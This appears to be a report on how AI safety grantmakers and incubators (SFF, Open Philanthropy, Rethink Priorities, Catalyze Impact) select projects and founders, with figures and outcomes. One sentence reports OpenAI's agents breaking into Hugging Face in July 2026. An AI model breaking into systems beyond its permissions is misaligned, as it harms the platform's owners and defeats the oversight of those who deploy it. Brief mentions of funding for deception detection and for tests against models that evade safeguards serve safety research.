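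The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports recommendations totaling $34.33 million, above the $10–20 million the fund had expected. An outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), found that 86% of the money went to AI. The round had a main panel of six recommenders and two panels of three, one for projects on freedom and one for projects on fairness. The fund had expected each small panel to allocate $2–4 million, but the freedom panel allocated $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main panel, and the fairness panel allocated $1.8 million. This split resulted from the recommenders' figures, Tallinn's view of the recommenders and his final adjustments, rather than from a plan set in advance. A project's chances therefore depended heavily on which recommenders had his confidence that year.

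### Plans to rebuild it

Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, is now a sharp critic of the fund. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, he said he was proud of the S-process but thought the fund's managers had become too averse to risk and too fond of rules. He said applicants must enter answers in several places and can lose a grant by forgetting one. Chen, who had applied to the fund, called its application the most complicated he had ever seen, but praised the fund for letting grantees spend the money as they see fit.

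Habryka said the fund had blocked Speculation Grants for all advocacy organisations in its 2026 round, when about 25 groups had been counting on the money. This decision finally prompted him to act. He guessed that it delayed between $3 million and $10 million. The fund's side isn't public, and Habryka has an interest in the dispute, because his organisation was recommended $1.3 million in the 2025 round and he was planning a competitor.

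He planned to open his platform to several donors, who could watch a round and see what their next million dollars would fund before deciding whether to give it. Letting donors decide last protects against a form of gaming that the S-process encourages. A recommender who expects others to fund a popular project can rate it low and keep their own share for a favourite. If every recommender does this, the popular project gets nothing. A donor who reads the recommenders' reasoning can spot the gaming and move money away from whoever did it.

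Habryka wanted funding rounds every three months, and eventually every month, with recommenders reading only applications they understand. He found it absurd that a specialist in AI had to read about biological defences. The fund responded in its guidance for the 2026 round that recommenders need only skim every eligible application. Habryka hoped to distribute about $10 million in a first round in August 2026. The established fund expected to distribute $20–40 million across its 2026 rounds, including new ones for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

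### Requests for proposals

Grantmakers using the S-process or regranting wait for somebody to propose a project. A request for proposals (RFP) avoids the wait, as Nonlinear had argued in 2021. But a funder can describe what it wants too loosely, as the Future Fund did in its open call. The areas of interest ranged from AI to space governance, and staff found that many applicants had forced existing plans to fit them.

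Open Philanthropy was much more specific in its call for technical AI safety research, which opened in February 2025 with about $40 million available. Staff listed 21 research areas, including how to make models harder to attack and how to understand what happens inside them. Applicants first sent an expression of interest of up to 300 words, and staff invited promising applicants to write a full proposal.

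The short first stage saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose 500 teams apply, a short note takes 3 hours to write and a full proposal takes 40. If every team writes a full proposal, they spend 20,000 hours in total. If every team writes a note and 100 are invited to write a full proposal, they spend 1,500 + 4,000 = 5,500 hours. However, a 300-word limit may favour ideas that are easy to explain and researchers whose names the staff already know.

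The call helped Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, more than triple its yearly giving for technical safety research. This is good evidence that enough capable researchers were willing to apply, which Nonlinear could only assume. It is too early to judge the research, since most of the projects have had little more than a year. The growth also doesn't show that an RFP can create organisations, because a university laboratory can take up a listed question with its existing staff and equipment, while a new organisation needs someone to leave a job.

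A detailed list also gives its writers a great deal of influence. If they leave out a promising area, researchers in it have a reason to switch to something on the list, and the area becomes more neglected. Having several funders with different lists reduces this danger. Schmidt Sciences, for example, invited proposals in spring 2026 for research on the risks of frontier AI, with grants of up to $5 million, and ran a smaller programme on detecting deception in language models, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. An RFP also need not be a funder's main method. *Funding* notes that most of Coefficient's money still goes to projects its staff have sought out.

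### How well the choices turned out

Funders have published far more about how they choose than about whether they chose well. The best-known outside check is a 2021 review by the researcher Nuño Sempere, who looked up the outcomes of 23 grants the Long-Term Future Fund had made in late 2018 and early 2019. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and that six had fallen short, and he found too little information to judge the other six.

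That is a respectable record for speculative grants, but it rests on one person's assessment of a small sample, based mostly on public information. The fund's managers and methods have also changed since then. And a grant can meet expectations while achieving less than a rejected project would have.

Measuring the effect of a grant would require following the rejected applicants too. A reader of the Future Fund's update suggested that, if a fund accepts everything above a certain score, someone could compare the projects just above the line with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally promising, so a large difference between them a few years later would be due mostly to the money. The fund could also have chosen at random among borderline cases. Its 1,700 applications would have made an unusually good sample, but it closed before anyone could try either method.

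The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, because other bodies pay out the money and set any reporting requirements (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). It also gives no feedback to applicants it turns down, so a founder with a fixable plan may never learn what to change.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund checks its volunteers' Speculation Grants by raising or lowering each volunteer's budget according to how later rounds value what they funded. Published totals allow a rough comparison between the volunteers' decisions and those of the fund's recommenders. In 2025 the organisations on the final list had already been awarded about $7.7 million in Speculation Grants, and only $0.59 million of that, or 8%, exceeded what the recommenders thought those organisations should get. In 2024 the excess was 18%. The volunteers' quick decisions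 therefore mostly matched the recommenders' slower ones, but these totals leave out any organisation that got a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation at all. Both groups may also share the same blind spots, so their agreement doesn't show that their judgments were accurate.

### Waiting times

| Route | Usual time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Future Fund regrant, 2022 | 72 hours |
| Future Fund open call, 2022 | About two weeks, but longer for 12% of applications |
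| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | 60 days or less |
| Speculation Grant, 2026 | A few weeks to a month |
| Full S-process round, 2026 | Six to eight months from announcement to results |

Lightspeed Grants, an earlier project of Habryka's, also let applicants who needed money quickly ask a few evaluators for it before the round ended. It distributed $8 million in 2023 and has been inactive since.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a charity usually receives its money within about 20 working days of approval, but that checks can add one to three months. An organisation with enough money for ten months that relied on a full round would have to apply almost as soon as it opened. The fund introduced Speculation Grants partly to cover this delay, so groups that lose access to them are in serious difficulty.

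Deciding quickly carries little risk when a grant is small and its worst outcome is a wasted salary. The Future Fund took longer over larger requests and unfamiliar fields, which seems better than one deadline for all requests.

### When evaluators know the applicants

AI safety is a small field, and the people best able to judge a project have often worked with its founders, or hope to. Excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant would leave mostly evaluators who know little about the work, so funders try to limit what evaluators with conflicts of interest can do.

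In the S-process, recommenders declare their conflicts of interest at the start. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the organisation but stays out of the rest of the discussion and can't give it money. This hurts the organisation's chances of funding less than it would in a committee that votes, because any other recommender can still fund it.

Two of the six main recommenders in the 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received a recommendation of $1,607,000, one of the largest on the list. The main panel recommended only $46,000 of this, and the freedom panel, on which neither man sat, recommended the other $1,561,000. Of the total, $1,392,000 was a pledge to match other people's donations, so the institute had to raise money from outside donors to get it. In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the three freedom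 recommenders when that panel recommended $33,000 for Balsa, which he founded.

These figures are consistent with the rule and aren't evidence of favouritism. But the rule can't remove subtler pressures. Recommenders spend months in meetings together, and one who has just praised a colleague's judgement may find it awkward to rate the colleague's organisation at zero. The fund protects against this mainly by publishing the sums, which panel recommended them, and the names of most recommenders. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, so readers can't check them for conflicts of interest.

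Habryka thinks the problem is worse at large foundations. He told Chen that Coefficient Giving now rarely publishes reasoning that outsiders can inspect, and that advisers to wealthy donors hold back good projects that might look strange or annoy another funder. He also doubts that anyone should be a full-time grantmaker, because people who only give money away lose touch with the work. He would prefer practitioners to judge one another part-time. This creates more conflicts of interest, because practitioners have more projects of their own to favour than full-time staff do, but it also gives them more ways to find out that they are wrong.

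## Rethink Priorities: from 300 ideas to one launch, 2023

The collapse of FTX also changed the plans of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018 that works on animal welfare, global health and AI. In early 2022 it had set up a team to find longtermist "megaprojects", which could make good use of a great deal of money and staff. After the collapse, the team spent three months looking for another purpose. Its leader, Ben Snodin (2023), explained in a strategy post that it had decided to help people start smaller projects. This changed the team's work less than it might seem, because most of the ideas it had liked best in 2022 hadn't needed to be huge.

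The Existential Security Team, as it became known, began the new programme in April 2023 and soon had four people working on it, all generalists with one to five years' experience working on existential risk. Some had already co-founded small projects, such as Condor Camp, which looks for talented people in Brazil. At first they considered every kind of existential risk. After about two months they restricted the programme to AI, because growing public awareness seemed to have made AI projects more likely to succeed.

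### The numbers at each stage

In December Snodin published a retrospective, *Incubating AI x-risk projects* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which gives figures for each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas collected | about 300 | |
| Ideas seriously considered | 19 | 6% |
| Ideas taken to a founder search | 4 | 21% |
| Founding teams | 1 | 25% |

The last percentage is a poor measure of how hard it is to find founders, because the team ran a full, formal search for only one of the four ideas, and that search produced a founding team. The table also omits an AI advocacy project that grew out of the research. The team began running it in June with its own staff.

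The incubation work took about 2.5 FTE-years between April and December, and the advocacy project took another 0.4. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Snodin listed a temporary research fellow's salary as $69,000 a year. At that rate, 2.5 FTE-years would cost about $170,000 in salaries, before taxes, travel and management. The team also set aside about $65,000 to start the new project. In its annual summary, Rethink Priorities (2023) attributes 10% of its spending, roughly $1.1 million, to existential security, but that figure also covers the rest of the year and the team's other work.

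Snodin estimated that five people with similar skills could launch about two projects a year. That is 2.5 FTE-years per project, the same as for the first launch, so he was assuming that later launches would take as much work. They might have taken less, because the team had already sorted its ideas, or more, because it had already used one of its favourites.

### A hundred hours of sorting

Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* lists 20 of the ideas that passed the first screening. Eleven concern AI, five concern pandemics, and three would improve research or grantmaking within effective altruism. The last, a crisis planning unit, could deal with either AI or pandemics.

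About 80% of the 300 ideas came from outsiders, through a public call and private requests, and staff thought of the rest. Three researchers spent about two minutes scoring each idea in a weighted factor model, the kind of table Charity Entrepreneurship uses. One or two trusted specialists in the relevant fields commented on the best ideas. A researcher then spent half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning.

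All this took about 100 hours, and no idea got more than about an hour. If all three researchers scored every idea, the scoring took 300 ideas × 2 minutes × 3 researchers = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours. The half-hour reviews took another 15 hours. The researchers presumably spent the rest collecting ideas, talking to specialists and writing.

In 2022 the team used five criteria: reduction in existential risk, cost, tractability, downside risk and whether Rethink Priorities was well placed to help. It grouped the ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers disagreed. Measuring disagreement is useful because an average can hide it. Suppose three scorers rank one idea 10th, 12th and 14th, and another 2nd, 4th and 30th. Both average 12th, but the scorer who ranked the second idea 30th may know of a flaw that the others missed. By 2023 the criteria had changed. Rethink Priorities' *Existential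 Security Incubation* keeps impact, cost and downside risk, and adds neglectedness and how easily someone could test the idea in a pilot.

A reader of the list asked whether the process considered cost-effectiveness. The team replied that it scored both cost and impact, but called the impact score "basically just a guess" at what a project would achieve if executed really well, around the 90th percentile. It scored ideas this way because it expected most of its own impact to come from a few great successes. It didn't estimate cost-effectiveness explicitly, and it had few empirical studies to consult.

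This way of scoring favours ideas that only an exceptional team could carry out. Suppose a policy institute would do 100 units of good if a founding team in the top 10% ran it, and none otherwise. A training course would do 30 units with such a team and 20 with any other. The institute scores 100 and the course 30. But if the incubator has a 10% chance of recruiting such a team, the institute's expected value is 10 units and the course's is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21. The institute has the higher expected value only if that chance is above about 22%. The Rethink Priorities team was therefore counting on finding excellent founders, which later proved harder than it expected.

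The published list gives no scores and no ranking beyond a tentative top five. The post doesn't explain why, but one good reason would be that readers might have mistaken the scores, which were two-minute guesses, for measurements.

The team estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea on the list after another five to ten hours' work, roughly the rate in its previous round in 2022. On that estimate, it would drop about eight of the 20 ideas. Finding out which eight would take 100 to 200 hours, one to two times as long as the first sift.

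The team took only four of the 19 ideas it seriously considered to a founder search. These later figures don't show whether the estimate was right, because the 19 weren't the published 20 and the team could set an idea aside for reasons other than merit. Still, Snodin says that good projects were harder to identify than he had expected, and that the team spent many hours on ideas it eventually judged too weak to incubate.

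The team left some of its most promising ideas out of the published list of 20 because they were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky. This makes sense for an idea that would be dangerous if handled carelessly, or that a contributor shared in confidence. But it also means that the ideas most in need of criticism got none from the public, and that two groups could start the same sensitive project without knowing about each other. The team published some other risky ideas with warnings. For example, it advised anyone interested in its proposal for coordination between AI labs to consult other groups first, and said that only a few well-placed people should try it.

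### What an entry left out

The entry for a "crisis planning and response unit" is typical. Rethink Priorities argues in three short paragraphs that a crisis can make large changes possible, but that people often struggle to act well in one, or even to notice that it has begun. The unit might give early warnings, plan responses to particular scenarios, protect the supply of critical goods and keep reserve staff ready. The entry names Dendritic, an early-stage project with the same purpose for biological catastrophes, and links to several older proposals.

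The entry doesn't say who would act on the unit's advice, which of the four tasks should come first, what the first year would cost or what kind of person should run it. It also contains no argument against the idea.

Marie Davidsen Buhl, who wrote most of the list, spent about 20 hours on a fuller proposal for an AI version. She kept the scenario planning but left out the early warnings, because she thought the signs of an AI crisis would be hard to specify well enough to monitor. She also left out the reserve staff, since similar projects had struggled. One of them, ALERT, had looked for a founder in 2022 but never got started.

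In her version, a small team would choose a scenario, such as a war between the United States and China or strong evidence that human-level AI was a year away. It would work out how organisations concerned with AI risk ought to respond, ask them what they would do, and recommend ways to close any gap between the two. It might also run simulation exercises for their leaders. For a pilot, two people could spend a month writing a report on one scenario, costing about $16,000 in salaries.

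Buhl also listed objections. The people best suited to the work might do more good in AI governance directly, and others had already done a fair amount of this kind of thinking. Senior people might not spare the time to take part, and a leaked report could reveal sensitive information. She was only moderately excited about the project and thought an existing organisation could easily run it.

In 20 hours, she turned a list of aims into something two people could test in a month, and her work also weakened the case for founding a new organisation. Doing the same for all 300 ideas would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person, so an incubator needs some quick way to sift them first.

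### Scarce money and few founders

The team decided at the end of 2023 to stop looking for outside founders by default, although it was only about two months late in reaching its main goal of one launch by the end of October. One of Snodin's three main reasons for the decision was that funders had set a higher bar and taken longer to decide than he had expected, even allowing for the collapse of FTX.

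They were also sceptical of incubation itself. Some weren't sure that the field needed new projects more than it needed help for existing ones. They wondered whether founders do better with ideas they have developed themselves. They thought the hardest part might be finding outstanding founders, and saw little reason to think this team would be especially good at it.

Scarce money also makes a new project less valuable, which Snodin regarded as the most important consequence of the shortage. Suppose a project would do 10 units of good. If donors have money to spare, launching it adds all 10. If they can fund it only by dropping another project that does 8, the launch adds 2, and the incubator's own costs may exceed that.

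Rethink Priorities was short of money too. It reported that fundraising had been harder in 2023 and that funding gaps were the main limit on its impact. In one appeal, it described a fight to survive as an intellectually independent organisation (Rethink Priorities, 2023). In another post, it said that its Existential Security Team had managers with time to spare but lacked the money to hire people for them to manage. The team asked for $61,000 to employ a research fellow for up to five months. It also wanted a "founder in residence", an entrepreneur who would have a 12-month contract to study a field and then found a project in it (Manifund, *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team Founder in Residence hire*). In December Snodin listed this among the approaches the team hadn't tried.

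Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* (2024) records a $2.1 million grant in January 2024, shared between existential security and five other programmes. Snodin had predicted that funding for AI projects would improve significantly within one or two years. He was about right, as Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

Snodin also cited a weak supply of founders. The team had hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, and planned to present its ideas to a group of them that Mike McCormick had assembled. Focusing on AI made this much harder. Like the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, the team found few ideas that suited people with ordinary business experience. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also had to care about extreme risks, because someone who didn't might do serious harm.

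In its one full founder search, Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for someone to start a programme preparing students for careers in US policy. The founder would receive $4,500 to $6,500 a month before tax during the pilot, then have to raise the money for any salary. Familiarity with US policy was desirable but not essential.

Snodin says few candidates had the skills the team ideally wanted, such as a thorough knowledge of US policy careers. Someone with that knowledge probably had a secure job in Washington, and would have been giving it up for a few months' guaranteed pay. Snodin recognised that this insecurity might have put off the most experienced people, and he had little confidence in conclusions from a single search. The search therefore shows who would accept these terms, and a better-funded incubator might have found a stronger pool.

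### New organisation or existing one

Snodin also found that many AI ideas didn't need an incubator. It often made more sense to persuade an existing group to take on a new research agenda. A commenter on the retrospective had come to the same view. An established think tank already has the staff, money, contacts and reputation that a new team has to build up. In a small field where reputation matters, building these up could easily take most of a new organisation's first year.

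Buhl argued, however, that although scenario planning would help everyone concerned with AI risk, no existing organisation would benefit enough to invest in it properly. Even if one hosted the project, it might move the staff to its own work when that became urgent, while a separate team would have no other job.

A new organisation can also avoid associations that would hamper an old one. The published list included suggestions that some AI policy programmes be separate from effective altruism and longtermism, or aimed at American conservatives. A think tank known for its effective altruist donors would find it difficult to run either kind of programme.

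A founder can also start inside a host organisation and leave later, and Rethink Priorities had more experience with this than with incubation. In 2023 its Special Projects team supported 11 outside organisations and initiatives, which together spent $5.1 million. Several, including the AI safety group Apollo Research, were fiscally sponsored. Fiscal sponsorship removes much of the administrative reason to use an existing organisation, but it doesn't give founders knowledge or a reputation.

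Rethink Priorities also created an AI organisation that year by turning its own AI governance department into a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute's work accounted for $1.5 million of spending in 2023, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, which reproduces a tax filing. Comparing the institute with the incubator isn't fair, because the department already had staff and a research programme. This also makes the route attractive, since the people had worked together, funders could read what they had written, and nobody had to persuade a stranger to adopt the idea.

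### Scores or expert opinion

Snodin came to think the weighted factor model hadn't been the best way to choose projects. When a reader asked why, he gave what he called an intuition-based "hot take". As he remembered it, the scores hadn't differed much from the researchers' first intuitions. The researchers had also known little about what each project would involve when they scored it. He would have preferred to spend the time learning the views of the people central to AI risk work. He thought their knowledge of the field outweighed the danger of bias and groupthink.

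The agreement between scores and intuitions at Rethink Priorities mostly shows that fast scoring adds little, and is weaker evidence against the model itself. Two minutes for five criteria leaves 24 seconds for each, in which a researcher can do little more than write down an intuition, so the scores were likely to match. Charity Entrepreneurship's staff use the same kind of table but may spend hours looking for evidence to support the scores.

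Snodin's point about understanding is stronger, because so little evidence on AI projects has been published. At least once, the team thought it had found a gap in the field after a fairly thorough investigation, then learned that the area was crowded. Someone working in that area could probably have told the team this in a short call.

Experts are central partly because funders and colleagues already find their views convincing. If these experts share a mistaken belief about which risks matter, an incubator that relies on them may found three organisations on the same mistake. It will also miss whatever they have all overlooked, which may be where a new organisation would do the most good. After watching respected patrons lose interest in ideas those patrons had backed, the organisers of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had concluded that an incubator's staff must think through every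 idea themselves.

An incubator can get much of what Snodin wanted from experts without handing them the decision. Experts are excellent sources on who already does the work, why the last attempt failed and what an AI company would not agree to. Staff can mostly accept these as facts and check the important ones. But if an expert thinks the idea deserves two people's next five years, staff should ask for the reasoning and then put it to an expert who disagrees. The team had already consulted one or two specialists per field, but chiefly to identify ideas that looked especially good or bad, and it could have learned more from their reasons.

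Expert approval also makes it easier for a project to raise money, whether or not the experts are right, because funders often ask the same people for advice. For a founder with four months' pay, this may decide whether the project survives, but an incubator shouldn't mistake easier fundraising for evidence that the project will work.

Snodin also suggested that an incubator might build up deep knowledge and contacts in one area, such as US AI policy, before considering particular projects. Its staff could then think of good ideas themselves and would know when an expert was wrong. But a person with this knowledge might do more good by founding an organisation than by advising founders. Snodin often advised people who wanted to start an incubator to found something else first.

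### What became of the projects

The project the team launched began as an entry on the published list, under "field building for AI policy". One reader with experience of British policy liked the idea but found the description unconvincing. The reader saw little point in placing people in government without telling them what changes to pursue, and thought a policy also needs support from think tanks and lobbyists. The team replied that it did intend to give people the right knowledge and opportunities, and that it also favoured projects in those other areas.

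The founders, Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, were due to start in January 2024. Joseph had founded a university charity that raised $300,000 over three years, and Saxena was a lawyer who had worked on climate and nuclear law. According to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, they had four to six months to design and run a pilot for students and young professionals worried about AI. Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 for up to four months of salaries and support. Renan Araujo, a former member of the team, added $25,000 for event costs from his budget as a Manifund regrantor.

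Araujo disclosed that he would also help supervise the project. The arrangement gave the project money in time for January, before other funders could have decided, but it meant that one of the people who had developed the idea also chose to fund it. His application named three ways the project could fail: the founders might run out of money while waiting for the next grant, the pilot might achieve nothing or do harm, and two people who had never worked together might not get on.

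There is no known report of the pilot's results. Founders Pledge's *Dr Aishwarya Saxena* says that she joined the charity as a climate researcher in August 2023, several months before the pilot was due to begin. She may have done both jobs, since the advertisement had allowed part-time founders. This is weak evidence of what happened to the project, but if it had grown into the large initiative its incubator hoped for, there would probably be more record of it.

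The advocacy project is even harder to assess. Snodin says it had a positive effect, but neither he nor Rethink Priorities has publicly named it. There may be good reasons for discretion in political work, but it leaves outsiders unable to check one of the programme's two main results.

Other people have since done work close to several of the listed ideas, in at least two cases through existing organisations, though none is known to have got the idea from the list. Soon after the team published its proposal for coordination between labs, leading AI companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, a body for cooperation on safety. A member of the team conceded that staff inside the companies were probably better placed to do this, and saw more room for work with open-source developers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which Araujo and another former team member had joined, took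 on a group of fellows in 2025, according to its *2025 AI Policy Fellows*.

Crisis planning has attracted more people. Convergence Analysis, an existing research group, argued for scenario planning in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* and then studied emergency preparedness in 2024. But people were still asking for basic plans in 2026. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo written for an event early that year, urges people in AI policy to prepare in detail for AI suddenly becoming the world's most important issue. According to its introduction, some readers found such planning very helpful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. On Manifund, the proposal *US policy communication playbook for an AI crisis* seeks money for a guide to advising the American government during such an emergency.

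Two commenters on the list were willing to help pay for one of its 20 ideas, independent reviews of past projects. Another wanted to start a business to reduce infections in nurseries. The list's entry on support for independent researchers mentioned Catalyze, an upcoming project that was then looking for funding.

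## Catalyze Impact: choosing founders before ideas, 2023 to 2026

Catalyze Impact began in 2023 with a plan to support independent AI safety researchers, who work on their own grants without an employer. It offered to help them raise money, find mentors and keep to a schedule, and to act as their fiscal sponsor. By that autumn its founder, Alexandra Bos, had a larger plan to help people start research organisations, which could then offer researchers ordinary jobs.

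Catalyze Impact compared the new programme to Charity Entrepreneurship's. Catalyze kept the training, the co-founder matching and the network of seed donors, but it expected applicants to bring their own ideas, whereas Charity Entrepreneurship chooses the ideas itself. Nonlinear had done roughly the reverse when it borrowed Charity Entrepreneurship's spreadsheet of scores.

### The case for more organisations

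In its funding proposal, Catalyze Impact argued that AI safety had too few research jobs, so many capable researchers and engineers who wanted to work in the field did independent research or took jobs elsewhere. Senior people from other fields mostly stayed away because someone with a mortgage and a family can't easily live from one grant to the next. Catalyze didn't expect existing organisations to grow fast enough to hire these people, since growth is difficult and not always in an organisation's interest.

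It based this on its own comparison of dozens of ways to build up the field, and on conversations with people who had founded an organisation or wanted to. It gave no count of vacancies or rejected applicants. Other people's figures were guesses. Yanni, whose forum question about an AI version of Charity Entrepreneurship had prompted Savoie's reply, guessed there was one job for every hundred talented people who were interested.

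Marius Hobbhahn made the fullest case in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He had recently started Apollo Research and warned readers that this made him biased. He thought the applicants in Apollo's ongoing hiring round could alone staff a handful of new organisations. He admitted that he had no solid method, but his best guess was that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor.

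Hobbhahn also argued that if making AI safe is about as hard as building the atomic bomb or landing on the moon, which took 130,000 and 400,000 people, the 100 to 500 people then working on alignment would have to increase about a thousandfold. He expected very powerful AI by 2033, so he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. At that rate, an organisation of 30 people would have to hire about 65 more in the first year. He thought existing organisations could manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two. His experience of turning away good applicants is better evidence than his comparison with these projects, which is loose because most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories, and alignment research has no obvious equivalent.

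Critics of this view thought the field lacked good research plans and people able to lead them, so new organisations would have little worthwhile to do. Hobbhahn replied that a new team could spend a year repeating or extending other people's work while it learned, and that many junior people would already make good mentors. Some held that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the results. He answered that nobody can identify them in advance and that they achieve more with a team around them. Before starting Apollo, he worried about finding operations staff, but plenty were available.

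He also thought little would be lost if a new organisation failed, because many of the people involved couldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. That is fair for the staff but less true of the founders, who are likely to be among the people existing organisations would most like to hire.

Joe, a reader of Catalyze's announcement, agreed that a better world would have many more AI safety organisations. But he said it didn't follow that starting many now would improve this one, or that an incubator could do this well. He argued that an incubator makes every kind of organisation a little easier to start, so founders will still choose the easy kinds, in areas where jobs and ideas are already plentiful. He also thought that funders discourage new thinking when they expect a finished plan within months, because a team with six months of funding to explore has to pick something safe or risk closing.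 He put the realistic minimum at two years of guaranteed funding. Catalyze promised to consider his points. Its later pilot lasted about three months and ended with a request for seed money, so the founders in it were under much the same pressure.

Another reader claimed that all the leading AI companies had come from attempts to found AI safety organisations, and asked how Catalyze would avoid helping to create one more. Somebody else objected that Anthropic had intended to build large models from the start, and that DeepMind didn't fit the description either. Catalyze said it would select founders who cared about safety, and help them write a protective charter and vet investors. Someone suggested that it keep an option to buy each organisation for a billion dollars, so that founders would have less reason to grow beyond that value. Hobbhahn responded to the same worry by saying that a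 group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model close to the frontier.

### From application to London

Catalyze first asked for $635,000 to take up to 20 people through a three-month programme, or about $32,000 per person. Almost half was for participants' accommodation and stipends, and none was for the organisations they would found. Catalyze said it could run a smaller version for $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, and it went ahead with an adjusted plan.

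Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, had kept it going with $15,000 from his budget as a Manifund regrantor, enough for three months. Many MATS scholars had told him they wanted to found organisations, but most had no business experience and few knew a suitable partner. His main reservation was that Bos and her colleague Kay Kozaronek hadn't built organisations of any size, and that nobody on the core team had much experience awarding grants in AI safety. A third colleague, Gábor Szórád, had managed teams of up to 8,200 people. Kidd advised them to test a small version first. He also disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, and that funders might credit MATS with anything its alumni founded there.

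Catalyze Impact accepted applications until 8 September 2024, and more than 200 people applied. Applicants needed either a preliminary plan for an AI safety research organisation or a willingness to work on somebody else's. Catalyze wanted technical people, such as researchers who had completed MATS, and organisers who had founded something before or could handle finance, law or hiring. Organisers needed only as much knowledge of AI safety as an introductory course provides. People with a mix of technical and organisational skills could also apply. Catalyze's staff interview applicants to its programmes and decide whom to admit.

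The participants spent November and December working together online on short projects, which developed the proposals and let people find out what a possible co-founder was like to work with. Towards the end, participants decided whether to commit to their partners, and staff separately assessed whether each pair was ready to continue. Rethink Priorities' two founders had no such trial, and Araujo had listed a clash between them as one way their project could fail.

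Teams that continued met in January 2025 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a workspace that AI safety groups share. They worked on their organisations, took advice from mentors and prepared to raise money. Catalyze had first planned two months in London but advertised one. It had warned that a shorter programme would leave teams little time to prepare for fundraising, and might put off senior people who needed financial security. Participants could request a stipend, which the original budget put at $2,400 a month with housing provided, an amount Catalyze called quite low.

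### Where ideas are vetted

Catalyze originally planned to judge applicants' ideas before admitting them. Staff would make a first selection, then show the proposals to a panel of outside experts with diverse opinions. Catalyze would consider how promising the panel found each proposal, whether it had a clear path to impact, and whether it could grow.

Catalyze didn't mention the panel in its 2024 call for applicants. The checks it did describe came later and were mostly about people. A partner had to be willing to join the project, staff had to approve the pair, and mentors then criticised the plan. Francesca Gomez, a founder from the pilot, said candid weekly feedback from staff and mentors had sharpened her team's thinking.

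This vetting is useful, but it is narrower than Charity Entrepreneurship's. Mentors ask how a team can make its plan work. Nobody has to compare that plan with 300 others, so a project can pass every check and still be worth much less than one that no applicant proposed. A bad idea also reaches donors before anyone has both the freedom and the incentive to reject it, because by January its founders have spent months on it and the staff know them well.

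### Introducing founders to donors

Catalyze Impact connects teams with two groups of funders. Its Seed Funding Circle is for people and organisations that can give at least $15,000 a year to non-profits, and its Investor Network is for those who can invest at least $20,000 a year in companies. Catalyze expected to hold about two rounds a year, the next in early February 2025. In each round, three to six non-profits would present proposals, and roughly $50,000 to $300,000 from the circle could launch one of them. Donors had no obligation to give, and could choose for themselves or defer to independent regrantors who knew the field.

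Three proposals at $50,000 each would need $150,000, and six at $300,000 each would need $1.8 million. If every donor gave $15,000 in a round, the circle would need between 10 and 120 donors to fund everything. Catalyze told donors to expect 2 to 10 hours' work per round, which allows between 20 minutes per proposal (six in two hours) and a little over three hours (three in ten hours). Most donors can't judge a new technical research plan in that time, so deferring to an expert makes sense. But if most of them defer to the same expert, that person's opinion largely determines whether a team gets funded.

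An incubator with its own money can tell founders what they will receive before they resign from their jobs, as Rethink Priorities did when it guaranteed up to $50,000. It can also back an unfashionable project that its staff understand better than outsiders do. But it has to raise the money first, and its staff may be too generous to a team they have coached for months, as the organisers of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found.

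An incubator that only introduces its teams to funders needs a much smaller budget than one that funds them itself, but its teams have to convince funders who didn't work with them during the program. The founders also bear more of the risk, because they may give up months of salary without any promise of funding. That is easier for someone with savings and no children than for a senior researcher with a family.

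Charity Entrepreneurship also relies on outside donors, but its staff have already researched the ideas at length, whereas Catalyze's donors had no comparable research to guide them. According to Catalyze Impact, three of its best teams had raised nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 from these donors by mid-2025. The differences may reflect good judgement about the projects or which founders a few donors happened to know.

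### The pilot's eleven organisations

The post in which Catalyze Impact introduced the pilot's organisations includes what each one planned and how much it wanted.

| Organisation | Plan | Legal form | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Test safeguards against AI models that try to evade them | Probably non-profit | $400,000 |
| Unnamed start-up | Automate alignment research | Company | $400,000 |
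| TamperSec | Detect tampering with AI hardware | Company | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Record mouse brains in order to emulate whole brains in software | Company | Investment, no sum given |
| More Light | Protect insiders who challenge AI companies | Non-profit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automate safety research | Probably non-profit | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Build AI control tools for everyday use | Non-profit | $500,000 |
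| Live Theory | Develop research methods that adapt to context | Non-profit at first | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Test AI agents that run for days or weeks | Probably non-profit | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | Give simulated agents social instincts modelled on biology | Non-profit | 475,000, no currency given |
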